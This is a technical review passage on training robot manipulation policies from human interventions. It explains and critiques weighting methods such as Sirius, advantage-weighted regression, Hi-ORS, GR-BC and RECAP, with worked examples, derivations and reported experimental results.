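### Sirius and its four classes

IWR puts all data except corrections into one class, so a careful demonstration gets the same weight as the robot's poor actions just before a takeover. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) lists the failure to suppress these actions among IWR's drawbacks.

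Sirius, which Liu and colleagues first presented in 2023, uses four classes: demonstrations, robot actions, interventions and pre-interventions. It works in rounds:

1. A person records between 30 and 80 demonstrations, depending on the task, and a first policy learns from them by plain cloning.
2. The policy runs under supervision, and the computer labels each step as a robot action or an intervention.
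3. The computer relabels the last 15 robot actions before each takeover as pre-interventions, to allow for the supervisor's reaction delay.
4. The new data joins all the earlier data. The computer counts the samples in each class and calculates the weights from the target shares.
5. A new policy trains on the weighted data while the current one keeps working and collects data for the next round.

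Liu and colleagues set the target share to 50% for interventions, following IWR, and to zero for pre-interventions. Demonstrations keep their actual share because they are valuable in the early rounds, when the robot's own actions are poor. Ordinary robot actions get the remaining share.

Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 samples:

| Class | Samples | Actual share | Sirius target share | Sirius weight | IWR weight |
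| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Robot action | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Pre-intervention | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Intervention | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

Robot actions get a weight of 30/65, or about 0.46, and interventions get a weight of 50/10, or 5. One corrective action therefore counts almost 11 times as much as an ordinary robot action. The weights still add up to 10,000, with 2,000 for demonstrations, 3,000 for robot actions and 5,000 for interventions.

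Sirius and IWR both give corrections half of the training weight. On a given dataset, any advantage of Sirius over IWR must therefore come from how it weights the rest of the data. Sirius shifts weight from the robot's actions to the demonstrations and drops the moments before a takeover.

A weight of zero stops the policy from copying those moments, but unlike the constraints in Expert Intervention Learning, it does not train the policy to avoid them. If the robot made the same mistake 20 steps before a takeover, outside the 15-step window, Sirius would give that action a weight of 0.46, and the policy would still learn to copy it.

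The weights also change as the robot improves. If corrections fell to 2% of the data and the target stayed at 50%, each one would have a weight of 25, and a few hundred human actions would make up half of the training. Sirius slows this change by keeping the data from earlier rounds, but with a fixed target, the policy should still depend more and more on a small group of samples.

### How well Sirius worked

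Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, a robot arm had to place a square nut over a column in one task, and assemble a hook and hang a wrench on it in the other. The real arm had to fit two gears onto their shafts in one task, and pack a coffee pod into a holder inside a drawer in the other. They ran three rounds, each with the same limit on new corrections as in the IWR experiments. The person and the robot together completed the task every time, so the researchers measured the policy's own success rate in separate trials without help.

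Sirius outperformed IWR throughout the rounds. Liu and colleagues report gains over the best earlier methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The simulated results are averages over three training runs, with 100 trials for each saved version of the policy. For the real tasks, the researchers trained each method once, tried five saved versions five times each, and then ran 32 trials with the one that looked best.

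The direction of the result is more certain than its size of 27%. With 32 trials, a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a single training run does not show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. One operator supervised each task, so that person's habits could also have affected the comparison.

Part of the gain accumulates over the rounds, because a better policy collects better data. Unweighted cloning on Sirius's own data also did clearly worse, and there the data was identical, so the weights themselves made a difference. (Liu and colleagues also compared Sirius with offline reinforcement learning, which struggled to learn useful values from this data.)

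The researchers also changed the weights one class at a time, using first-round data from the two simulated tasks. Success fell when they stopped giving extra weight to interventions, when they let the demonstrations' share shrink, and when they treated pre-interventions as ordinary robot actions. They then varied the target share of interventions from its natural level up to the point where no robot actions remained. Performance peaked at 50%. They argue that a small share wastes the corrections and a large one leaves too little variety in the data. This supports 50% as a starting point, but the best share could well differ for another task or in a later round when corrections are rarer.

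**Operator workload.** The proportion of steps under human control fell from round to round, and fell further with Sirius than with IWR. In the nut task, takeovers also became shorter and less frequent. These measures leave out the effort of watching the robot, which Sirius requires someone to do all the time.

*ARMADA* (2025), which describes a system that detects failures automatically, reports a smaller benefit in a later comparison on real robots. Two stages of further training reduced the rate of human intervention by 8.8 percentage points with Sirius and 23.3 with ARMADA. ARMADA had more room to improve because it rewinds the robot after a failure, which required more human control in the first round.

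A robot that learns while it works accumulates data indefinitely. By the third round, the memory held more than 3,000 attempts at the nut task and more than 1,600 at the hook task. Liu and colleagues limited it to 500 attempts per task, roughly 15% and 30% of the data, and compared five rules for what to delete: the attempts with the fewest interventions, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or random ones. Deleting the attempts with the fewest interventions was the only rule that matched or beat keeping everything, and the policy then needed half as many passes through the training data to reach 90% success. The rule may work because it preserves the most corrections or because it keeps the attempts in which the most unusual things happened. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

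### VLA models and dexterous hands

The policy in Sirius was a small recurrent network controlling an arm with a two-fingered gripper. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same weighting to Being-H0.5, a VLA that generates actions by flow matching, on an arm with a multi-fingered hand. It also set the target share for interventions at 50%.

Taking over a robot hand is harder than taking over a gripper because the operator has to control the arm and all the fingers together. In DexHiL, the operator steers the arm by moving a marked cube that a camera tracks, while a glove records the operator's fingers. When the operator presses a key to take over, the computer saves the positions of the cube and the robot's wrist. It then applies only the cube's movement from that point on to the arm, so the arm doesn't jump.

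DexHiL also discards more of the data before a takeover than Sirius does. If a person intervenes in an attempt, DexHiL keeps only the part from the last takeover to the end. Suppose a person takes over after 10 seconds, returns control at 13 seconds, and takes over again at 40. Sirius would keep the first correction and most of the robot's actions between the two takeovers, while DexHiL would discard all of the first 40 seconds. Han and colleagues argue that attempts with several takeovers contain incoherent motion, and that training on it can make the policy oscillate between conflicting behaviours. The drawback is that the first correction is lost, even if it was good.

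*RaC* (2025) ends the attempt as soon as the person has finished correcting, so it never records the robot's actions after the last takeover, which DexHiL keeps. In one simulated task, as the amount of data grew, the policy improved more with this early stop than when the robot continued after the correction, as in HG-DAgger.

Han and colleagues tested DexHiL on pulling a tissue from a pack and on grasping a plush toy. They trained a first policy on 30 demonstrations per task, then added 10 recordings per task in each of three rounds. For DexHiL these were attempts with corrections. One comparison policy also trained online but without the intervention weighting, and another received 10 more ordinary demonstrations per round. The table gives successes in 20 trials:

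| Task and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue, DexHiL | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Tissue, no intervention weighting | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Tissue, more demonstrations | 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Plush toy, DexHiL | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Plush toy, no intervention weighting | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Plush toy, more demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

In the final round of the tissue task, the difference between 19 and 16 successes could easily be due to chance, but this is much less likely for the difference between 13 and 4 with the plush toy. As in the threading task of Mandlekar and colleagues, online data without extra weight on the corrections did no better overall than the same number of additional demonstrations. Han and colleagues did not test the filtering rule separately, so its contribution is unknown.

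The DexHiL paper also reports that its method took 13 minutes of human work, compared with 20 for the policy trained only on demonstrations. Demonstrations lasted about 10 seconds each and corrections about 3, so 60 of each add up to 13 minutes. The total therefore appears to leave out the time people spent watching the robot.

More recently, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined balanced sampling with a label that the policy receives as an input. In *Training in Deployment*, they trained a robot policy with 3 billion parameters while the robot was working, in sessions of less than an hour. During training, the network receives each 50-step action chunk with a label for its source, human or policy. They leave out chunks that contain both human and policy actions. When the robot acts on its own, the label is always set to "human" so that the policy produces the kind of action a person would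 take.

In a task of inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, people controlled only 3.7% of the recorded steps. But training used equal numbers of human and policy chunks from the new data, which supplied five-sixths of all training samples. Corrections therefore made up about 42% of the training samples, close to the share in Sirius.

The policy completed 80% of the task's stages on average over 20 trials. It completed 65% without the source label, and 67.5% with the label but only the human chunks from the new data. This is one small test on one task, but the result is consistent with Mandlekar and colleagues' argument that the robot's own actions are worth keeping.

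### Differences in quality within a class

Gu and colleagues stress that their label records who produced an action, not how good the action was. The same is true of the classes in IWR and Sirius. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that both methods train the policy to copy whatever the robot did while nobody intervened, only with different weights.

The laundry robot's arm crumpled a folded shirt in an attempt that later succeeded. If the supervisor let the robot recover by itself, Sirius would give the crumpling the same weight as a neat fold, 0.46 in the example above. Human recordings have similar flaws. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes detours, hesitations and failed attempts even in successful demonstrations. If a demonstrator misses the slot twice before inserting a part, both misses get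 a weight of 1.

Sirius's zero weight for actions before a takeover is also crude. Li, Yang and colleagues weighted each action chunk by how much they estimated it advanced the task. In an assembly task, the robot's actions before a takeover received 0.42 times the weight of its normal actions. By this estimate, those actions were less useful than normal ones but still made some progress, and Sirius would discard them.

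The corrections are a larger concern because they carry half the weight. In the experiments of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If those scores are right, 30% to 48% of the corrections were no improvement at that moment, and at a target share of 50% they would make up 15% to 24% of the total training weight. These figures are probably too high because the scores may underrate human corrections, but a class weight still applies equally to good and bad corrections.

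Policy performance also depends on the operator. In the journal version of the Sirius work, Liu and colleagues asked 12 students to record 50 demonstrations each and supervise 150 attempts at the simulated nut task. Policies trained on a single student's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the demonstrations, since policies trained on them alone succeeded between 14.0% and 42.9% of the time. The students also differed widely in how much they intervened, controlling the robot for 19% to 57% of the steps. When the researchers pooled everyone's data, Sirius still outperformed IWR and unweighted cloning, although its weights did not account for the students' skill.

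Other systems differ in whether they treat every correction as good. Amin and colleagues mark every correction as a good action, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality, because these robots are hard to control. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) gives every correction a fixed weight of 1 until a value function has trained on enough of the robot's attempts, then uses learned weights.

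## Weighted imitation with weights from estimated progress

Weights based on who was in control are the same for a neat fold and a crumpled one if the robot made both. To weight them differently, a developer needs to estimate how much each action helped and have a rule for turning that estimate into a weight. Reinforcement learning theory provides such a rule, and training with it is still weighted cloning.

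### From advantage to weight

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive the rule from a search for a better policy. They start with a reference policy μ, which produced the recorded data, and look for a new policy π with a higher expected return J. The gain equals the average advantage of the new policy's actions, measured relative to μ:

J(π) − J(μ) = E[ A(o, a) ], with situations o and actions a from π

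Nobody has data from the situations that π will reach. Peng and colleagues therefore use the situations in the recorded data instead, which is a good approximation only while π stays close to μ. This gives a problem with a constraint:

maximise E[ A(o, a) ], with o from the data and a from π, subject to E[ KL(π ‖ μ) ] ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ μ) is the average of log(π/μ) over the new policy's actions. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that μ rarely takes.

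A Lagrange multiplier β turns the constraint into a price per unit of divergence. In each situation, the new policy then maximises

Σ π(a | o) A(o, a) − β Σ π(a | o) log[ π(a | o) / μ(a | o) ]

where the sums run over the actions. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a | o) to zero gives log(π/μ) = A/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. The best policy is therefore

π\*(a | o) = μ(a | o) exp( A(o, a) / β ) / Z(o)

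where Z(o) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A network still has to learn this policy. Matching π\* means maximising the average of log π(a | o) over actions drawn from π\*. Nobody has recordings of π\*, but it equals μ multiplied by a known factor, so weighting each recorded action by that factor gives the required average:

L(π) = − Σ wₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ), with wₜ = exp( Aₜ / β )

This is the weighted cloning loss, with a weight that depends on the estimated advantage. (Peng and colleagues leave out Z(o). That changes how much one situation counts relative to another, but not the comparison between actions in the same situation.)

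### The temperature

The multiplier β is called the temperature. In the earlier laundry example, the chunk that lays the sleeve neatly has an advantage of +50, and the chunk that drags it has an advantage of −250. If the reference policy lays the sleeve neatly five times out of six and drags it the other 17% of the time, the average advantage is zero, as the definition requires.

| Temperature β | Weight of the neat chunk | Weight of the dragging chunk | Chance of dragging under π\* |
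| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 10 | 148 | about 10⁻¹¹ | practically 0% |

Training is close to plain cloning at a high temperature, but at a low one the policy copies only the actions with the highest estimated advantages, which makes it sensitive to errors in those estimates. If the value function overrates a chunk by 50 points, the chunk's weight rises by 5% at a temperature of 1,000 but is multiplied by 148 at a temperature of 10. Developers often limit the weights for this reason. When Li and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression (AWR) as a comparison method, they capped the exponent and rescaled the weights in every batch to average 1.

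The formula also has two consequences at every temperature. The weights are never negative, so training copies a bad action less but does not push the policy away from it. An action that μ never takes has probability zero under π\*, so the method can only select among behaviours in the data. Human corrections are useful because they add actions the robot would not have tried.

An older method, reward-weighted regression, uses the return in the exponent instead of the advantage. With a reward of −1 per step, the return is −100 when a successful attempt has 100 steps left and −1,500 when it has 1,500 left. At a temperature of 100, the later moment would get about 1.2 million times as much weight, regardless of what the robot did at either moment. Subtracting the value of the situation removes this distortion, and Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial in their experiments.

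In each round of the full algorithm, the current policy collects attempts, a value network learns to predict their returns, and a new policy trains on the weighted actions. Data from earlier rounds stays in use, so the reference policy is a mixture of past policies. The method was competitive with established reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated benchmarks, and it trained animated characters, including a humanoid that performed a spin kick. These policies started from random behaviour and learned without human help. On a supervised robot, however, the reference is a mixture of human operators and earlier policies.

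Peng and colleagues compute the advantage as the actual return minus the predicted value. The return includes everything that happens afterwards, so if a robot folds a sleeve neatly and the shirt slides off the table two minutes later, the fold gets a low weight. Such errors average out over the many attempts available in simulation, but a real robot may have only a few hundred attempts.

### Keeping only successful attempts

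In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating values. They argue that networks that score actions become inaccurate when the action is a whole chunk. On the laundry robot, one second of motion consists of 700 numbers (14 joint and gripper positions at each of 50 steps).

Hi-ORS needs only a success label, which a person gives to each finished attempt. Every action in the attempt gets a weight of 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The policy trains on the successful attempts by flow matching while the robot collects more data. Return-based weights, exp(R/β), approach this filter when the temperature β is low. If success earns 1 point and failure 0, a successful attempt gets 2.7 times the weight of a failed one at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times the weight at 0.1.

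Hi-ORS lets an operator take over at any moment, and several times in one attempt, but keeps a correction only if the attempt succeeds. This excludes corrections that ruined the task, but it also discards good ones that came before an unrelated failure, which HG-DAgger would have kept. Hi-ORS also records at a higher frequency while a person has control, to capture small corrective movements. A second of human control therefore produces more training samples than a second of robot control, which has the same effect as giving the human data a higher weight.

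Lu and colleagues used Hi-ORS to fine-tune π0 on three tasks: raising an arm to a target pose, packing detergent from a conveyor belt into a box, and inserting a thin moisturiser container into its base. After 1.5 hours of training on the robot, the policy succeeded in 80% of attempts at the insertion task. Across the three tasks, the average success rate was 23.3% higher than with behaviour cloning. Hi-ORS also outperformed two reinforcement learning methods on the packing and insertion tasks. One of them, HIL-SERL, matched Hi-ORS's best result at raising the arm.

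The insertion task also shows how much the method depended on people:

| Change to Hi-ORS | Success in the insertion task |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| No human corrections | 0% |
| Trained classifier instead of human success labels | 60% |
| Pauses left in the training data | 20% |
| Different learning-rate schedule | 50% |

If a policy almost never succeeds, the filter has almost nothing to keep, so the first successes have to come from attempts with human help. Lu and colleagues attribute the classifier's lower score to false positives, which occurred while people were helping the robot recover. But each figure comes from 10 trials, so the difference between 80% and 60% could easily be chance. Lu and colleagues say that changing the schedule had a minor effect, although the measured rate fell to 50%. The drops to 0% and 20% are much harder to explain by chance.

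The filter keeps an attempt in which the robot missed, lifted the object and tried again, if it eventually succeeded. The trained policy used such recoveries. Its success rate rose when the researchers allowed more retries, while the cloned policy's success rate hardly changed.

The drawback is that mistakes made during successful attempts stay in the data. In the laundry attempt where the arm crumpled a folded shirt and the robot later recovered, Hi-ORS would give the crumpling a weight of 1. In a failed attempt, it would discard every neat fold. This matters little in these experiments, where attempts last about 20 seconds, but in a 5-minute laundry job, one mistake at the end would discard 15,000 commands. Filtering also hides how often risky actions fail. If a risky grasp works one time in three, the filtered data contains only the times it worked. Lu and colleagues list both longer tasks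 and this bias towards risky behaviour as open problems.

### Measuring progress through a graph of recorded states

Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning, or GR-BC, assigns a weight to each chunk and can reuse the good parts of failed attempts. Li and colleagues weight a chunk by how far it shortens the remaining path to success, where the path may run through any of the recorded attempts. The method works as follows:

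1. The computer takes a snapshot every 15 frames, or every half second, from all demonstrations and robot attempts. Each snapshot becomes a node in a graph. The node stores a numerical summary of three camera images and whether the gripper is open or closed.
2. It links each node to the next one in the same recording, at a cost of 15 frames.
3. It links nodes from different recordings if they look alike. The two nodes must be among each other's 20 nearest neighbours in all three camera views, and the gripper must be in the same state. The less alike the images are, the more the link costs.
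4. It connects the end of every successful attempt to a common goal at no cost. The ends of failed attempts get no such connection.
5. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, searches backwards from the goal and gives every node its smallest remaining cost R, measured in frames.
6. The computer converts R into a progress score p = 1 − R/R_max, limited to the range from 0 to 1. R_max is set so that 95% of the nodes with a path to the goal have a smaller R.

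A chunk that covers 30 frames then gets a weight based on Δ, the increase in progress from its start to its end:

w = 1 + 0.5 tanh(20Δ) if Δ > 0.002 and progress never falls more than 0.03 below its starting value; otherwise w = 0

In one task, R_max was 255 frames. If a 30-frame chunk brings the robot 30 frames closer to the goal, Δ is 0.118 and the weight is 1.49. If the robot hesitates and gets only 6 frames closer, the weight is 1.22. A chunk that ends further from the goal than it started gets zero weight. So does a chunk in which the robot falls back 10 frames and then recovers, because the temporary drop of 0.039 exceeds the limit. With these settings, every accepted chunk has a weight between 1.02 and 1.5, so the method works mostly by dropping chunks.

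A value function estimates the average outcome of past behaviour, while the remaining path comes from the best route that the graph search finds in the data. If the robot usually needs another 1,500 steps from a half-folded shirt but once finished in 900, the value is close to −1,500, while the remaining path is at most 900.

Links between recordings make failed attempts usable. In a task where the robot fits a part into a socket, no snapshot from a failed attempt had a path to the goal without these links, and 62% of all chunks got a weight of zero. With the links, 98% of those snapshots had a path, and the share of chunks with zero weight fell to 25%. Without the gripper check, 16% of the links joined a snapshot with an open gripper to one with a closed gripper, which creates shortcuts that the robot cannot physically take.

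Li and colleagues tested whether the progress score separates success from failure on 30 successful and 30 failed attempts per task. The score classified all of them correctly, whereas the four trained progress models recognised at most 14 of 30 failures on average. This comparison favours the graph, which already contained the test attempts with their outcomes. A stricter test used a graph of 100 screw-tightening demonstrations and scored new attempts without using their outcomes. The score misclassified two of 18 successes and none of 17 failures.

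The researchers trained policies on a real arm for four precise tasks: fitting the part into its socket, inserting a graphics card, tightening two small screws, and inserting a memory stick. They alternated between collecting attempts with human takeovers and retraining offline. GR-BC reached the highest final success rate on all four tasks. The comparison method gave every recorded chunk, human or robot, the same weight. For the graphics card, the researchers repeated the training with three VLAs.

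| VLA and weighting | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-VLA, equal weights | 0% | 8% | 17% | 63% |
| X-VLA, GR-BC | 0% | 14% | 67% | 92% |
| π0.5, equal weights | 3% | 12% | 18% | 55% |
| π0.5, GR-BC | 3% | 14% | 69% | 93% |
| SmolVLA, equal weights | 0% | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| SmolVLA, GR-BC | 0% | 10% | 12% | 35% |

The gain over equal weights is large and appears with all three models, although only on this task. GR-BC's lead over AWR is less conclusive because the researchers used one temperature for all tasks and rounds, without tuning it for each task. AWR also depended on a trained critic, and Li and colleagues attribute the high weights on harmful chunks to the critic's errors.

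GR-BC has a similar weakness, since two situations that look alike but differ physically can create a false shortcut. It also can't score situations unlike anything in the data. A shorter path isn't necessarily safer, because GR-BC measures path length in frames and ignores force and collision risk.

### Labelling data instead of discarding it

AWR, Hi-ORS and GR-BC all learn little or nothing from the chunks they rate as poor. For this reason, Amin and colleagues describe weighted regression as a kind of filtered imitation. Their method, RECAP, trains on all the data at full weight and adds a label to the policy's input to mark whether the action was good.

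The idea builds on *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), which examined whether supervised learning could produce effective policies without expert demonstrations. A clumsy attempt to fold a shirt can still teach the policy what a low-scoring action looks like. If the policy learns to produce good or bad actions according to a score label, the developer can request good ones when the robot runs.

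RECAP's label is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". A chunk is labeled positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. The label comes just before the actions in the policy's input, so it affects the actions but not the other text the model generates. When the policy controls the robot, the label is always set to positive.

Amin and colleagues connect this to the same problem of improving on a reference policy. They replace AWR's exponential with the probability that an action gets a positive label:

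π̂(a | o) ∝ μ(a | o) · P(positive | o, a)ᵏ

A cited proof shows that this policy does at least as well as the reference when P(positive | o, a) rises with the advantage. By Bayes' rule, P(positive | o, a) is proportional to μ(a | o, positive) / μ(a | o). If k = 1, the μ(a | o) terms cancel and the improved policy is μ(a | o, positive), which the network learns from the labelled data.

The robot in the earlier example drags the sleeve 17% of the time. If noisy estimates gave a positive label to 60% of the neat chunks and 10% of the dragging chunks, dragging would make up only 3% of the positive chunks. With k = 2, it would fall to about 0.6%.

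Using a value of k above 1 requires predictions from the policy both with and without the label, so the developers leave the label out of 30% of the training samples. During flow matching, the robot's computer can then multiply the difference between the two predicted directions by k. Amin and colleagues found that high values of k made the robot's motions too aggressive. They mostly used k = 1, sometimes values between 1.5 and 2.5, and relied on the threshold to control how selective the policy was.

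With unlimited data and a perfect network, setting k = 1 would give the same policy as cloning only the positive chunks, because μ(a | o, positive) is the distribution of those chunks. Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from how a real network learns from limited data. The negative chunks still train the parts of the network that both labels share, and Amin and colleagues say they keep these chunks to benefit from more data.

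### RECAP's value function and threshold

The labels require a value function because a success label doesn't show when in an attempt the robot made a mistake. On the company's website, Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for the coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot struggles only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter, but the mistake was the grasp. If attempts that start with such a grasp usually end badly, the predicted value should already fall when the robot grasps the portafilter.

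The value network has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller vision-language model, with 670 million parameters. It predicts the return from the images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of remaining steps. The developers rescale the returns to lie between −1 and 0, based on the longest attempt at each task. If that attempt lasted 10,000 steps, a situation 1,500 steps from success would have a value of −0.15.

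To estimate this number, the network assigns probabilities to 201 intervals and averages the intervals, weighted by those probabilities. It learns from the return that actually followed. The estimate therefore reflects the behavior of whoever produced the data, which means human demonstrators in pretraining and later a mixture of demonstrators and the robot's own policies. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced methods could give better estimates, but they found this one simple and reliable.

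During training on a particular task, the advantage covers the next 50 steps, or one second. Pretraining instead uses the return from the rest of the attempt, as in AWR. That estimate is noisier, but it requires only one run of the value network per sample, and the researchers found it works well with large and varied data.

The threshold is usually not zero. In their appendix, Amin and colleagues report that about 30% of the demonstration data is labeled positive in pretraining, and about 40% of the robot's attempts in later training. The main text instead puts the pretraining threshold at the 30th percentile of the predicted values, which isn't obviously equivalent. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they labeled only about 10% positive because the policy trained on demonstrations was already reliable but slow. A negative label can therefore mean that a chunk was ordinary, and the policy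 learns to imitate its fastest and most effective moments.

### The training loop and the rule for corrections

RECAP trains in the following order:

1. The value network learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. The policy then trains on the same demonstrations with advantage labels.
2. The policy trains on demonstrations of the target task, all of them labelled positive.
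3. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
4. The value network trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
5. The computer updates the labels, and the policy trains on the data with the new labels. The process then returns to step 3.

In steps 4 and 5, both networks restart from their pretrained versions, which the researchers found keeps the networks from drifting over several rounds. The value network is needed only for training, so the finished policy runs no slower than before.

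Corrections are an exception to the advantage rule. RECAP gives every correction that the operator saves a positive label, whatever its estimated advantage, while the robot's own actions in the same attempt get labels from the value network. Gu and colleagues label actions by who took them, whereas RECAP does this only during corrections and otherwise labels actions by their estimated advantage.

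RECAP doesn't need the fixed window before a takeover that Sirius uses. If the value falls three seconds before the operator reacts, RECAP can label that stretch negative and keep the rest positive. The table compares how the methods treat the same recordings, with a 50-step advantage for AWR.

| Recorded chunk | AWR | Hi-ORS | GR-BC | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot crumples a shirt, then recovers and succeeds | Below 1 | 1 | 0 | Negative |
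| Robot folds a sleeve quickly, but fails later | Above 1 | 0 | Up to 1.5, if similar states led to success | Positive, if above the threshold |
| Person corrects slowly, and the attempt succeeds | Below 1 | 1 | Up to 1.5 | Positive |

The rule for corrections protects unusual but useful human actions that a value function might underrate, but it also makes the policy learn from clumsy corrections as if they were good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that a takeover disrupts the task. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and they leave speed and finer improvements to the robot's own attempts.

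Amin and colleagues used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts. They found that people had difficulty giving useful corrections as the robot approached the speed of the expert operators.

### RECAP's results

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Human raters checked each attempt against a list of quality criteria. The main tasks were:

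- folding and stacking a T-shirt or a pair of shorts within 200 seconds
- folding varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts with a limit of 500 seconds
- making a double espresso within 200 seconds, from grinding the beans to serving
- folding, labelling and stacking a cardboard box within 600 seconds

The baseline was the same model after step 2, before it had learned from its own attempts. Compared with this baseline, RECAP more than doubled throughput on varied laundry and espresso and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, where the baseline already succeeded nearly every time, the gain was mainly in speed. RECAP also had higher throughput there than AWR trained on the same data.

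There was little new data by pretraining standards. For espresso, a single round used 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 with corrections. For varied laundry, the numbers were 450 and 287.

Amin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task and evaluated it in the setting where they had collected its new data. The success rates therefore measure how much practice improves a robot at a particular job in a particular place, and a new kitchen or a different espresso machine could lower them.

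Longer demonstrations give some indication of reliability outside short trials. According to the paper, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, though the company's website gives the hours as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, or 18 hours. It also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Amin and colleagues report that it assembled and labelled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. The laundry demonstration is the closest of these to a test in an unfamiliar setting, but it has no comparison policy or success rate.

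RECAP trained the policy on T-shirts and shorts in two rounds, each using 300 attempts without human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%. The second mainly increased speed, and final throughput was 50% above the baseline. This is the clearest evidence that RECAP can improve a policy without human corrections, although people still judged every attempt.

Performance on the box task took longer to improve. Each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, while the success rate rose in both. The final policy folded and labelled the box within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. It had more trouble stacking the box, and most failures in this task happened because the robot ran out of time.

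The researchers also tested whether training could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a layout that often made the baseline fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues present this as learning from autonomous data alone, but the appendix to the paper's November 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. The 97% result shows that RECAP can remove a specific mistake from a policy, but it is unclear from the two accounts whether it did so without human corrections.

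## Reinforcement learning with human corrections on the real robot

RECAP collects several hundred attempts, retrains the policy offline and then collects more. Online reinforcement learning shortens this cycle to seconds because the networks update while the robot practises. It also removes a limit of weighted imitation, which can only select among recorded actions. People still take over when the robot goes wrong, but the policy can learn from a takeover without copying it.

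### How an actor and a critic learn

Most of these systems consist of two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in situation s if the actor chooses every action after that. Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor chooses an action and the robot executes it.
2. The computer stores the transition (s, a, r, s′), which is the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, in a memory called the replay buffer.
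3. The computer draws a random batch of stored transitions and moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards a target y.
4. It adjusts the actor so that its actions get higher estimates from the critic.

The target in step 3 combines the recorded reward with the critic's own estimate for the next moment:

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the current actor would choose next, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1.

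Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when a plug is fully inserted and 0 before that, and γ is 0.97. The critic's estimates start at zero. After a success at step 30, the target for step 30 is 1. Once the critic has learned this, the target for step 29 is 0.97, then 0.94 for step 28, and so on back to 0.41 for the first step. If another approach gets the plug in after 20 steps, its first action is worth 0.56. The actor therefore moves towards the faster approach, even without a separate reward for speed.

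Step 4 also pushes the actor towards any action whose value the critic overestimates, including actions nobody has tried. Many systems reduce this problem by training two critics and using the lower estimate. The robot also tends to try an overrated action soon, and the worse-than-predicted result then corrects the estimate. On a real arm, however, trying the action can bend a connector.

### Why human and robot data can share a buffer

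The target depends on what the recorded action led to and what the current actor would do next, not on who chose the recorded action. The critic can therefore learn from demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's attempts from an hour ago in the same batch. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's recent attempts, which makes them hard to use when every attempt takes robot time.

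Sirius copies every correction, even clumsy ones, whereas a critic learns only what each correction led to. If the person took a slow route to the socket, the actor can still learn a faster one.

### HIL-SERL

The system that most later work builds on is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. It trains a small policy from scratch for each task, using a pretrained image network to process the camera pictures. The policy sends 10 commands per second. Preparation and training go as follows:

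1. A person teleoperates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A classifier learns to recognise success from these images. It supplies the reward, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the person can take over with a SpaceMouse at any moment. The robot's own transitions go into a second buffer, and corrections go into both.
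4. Each training batch takes half its samples from each buffer.

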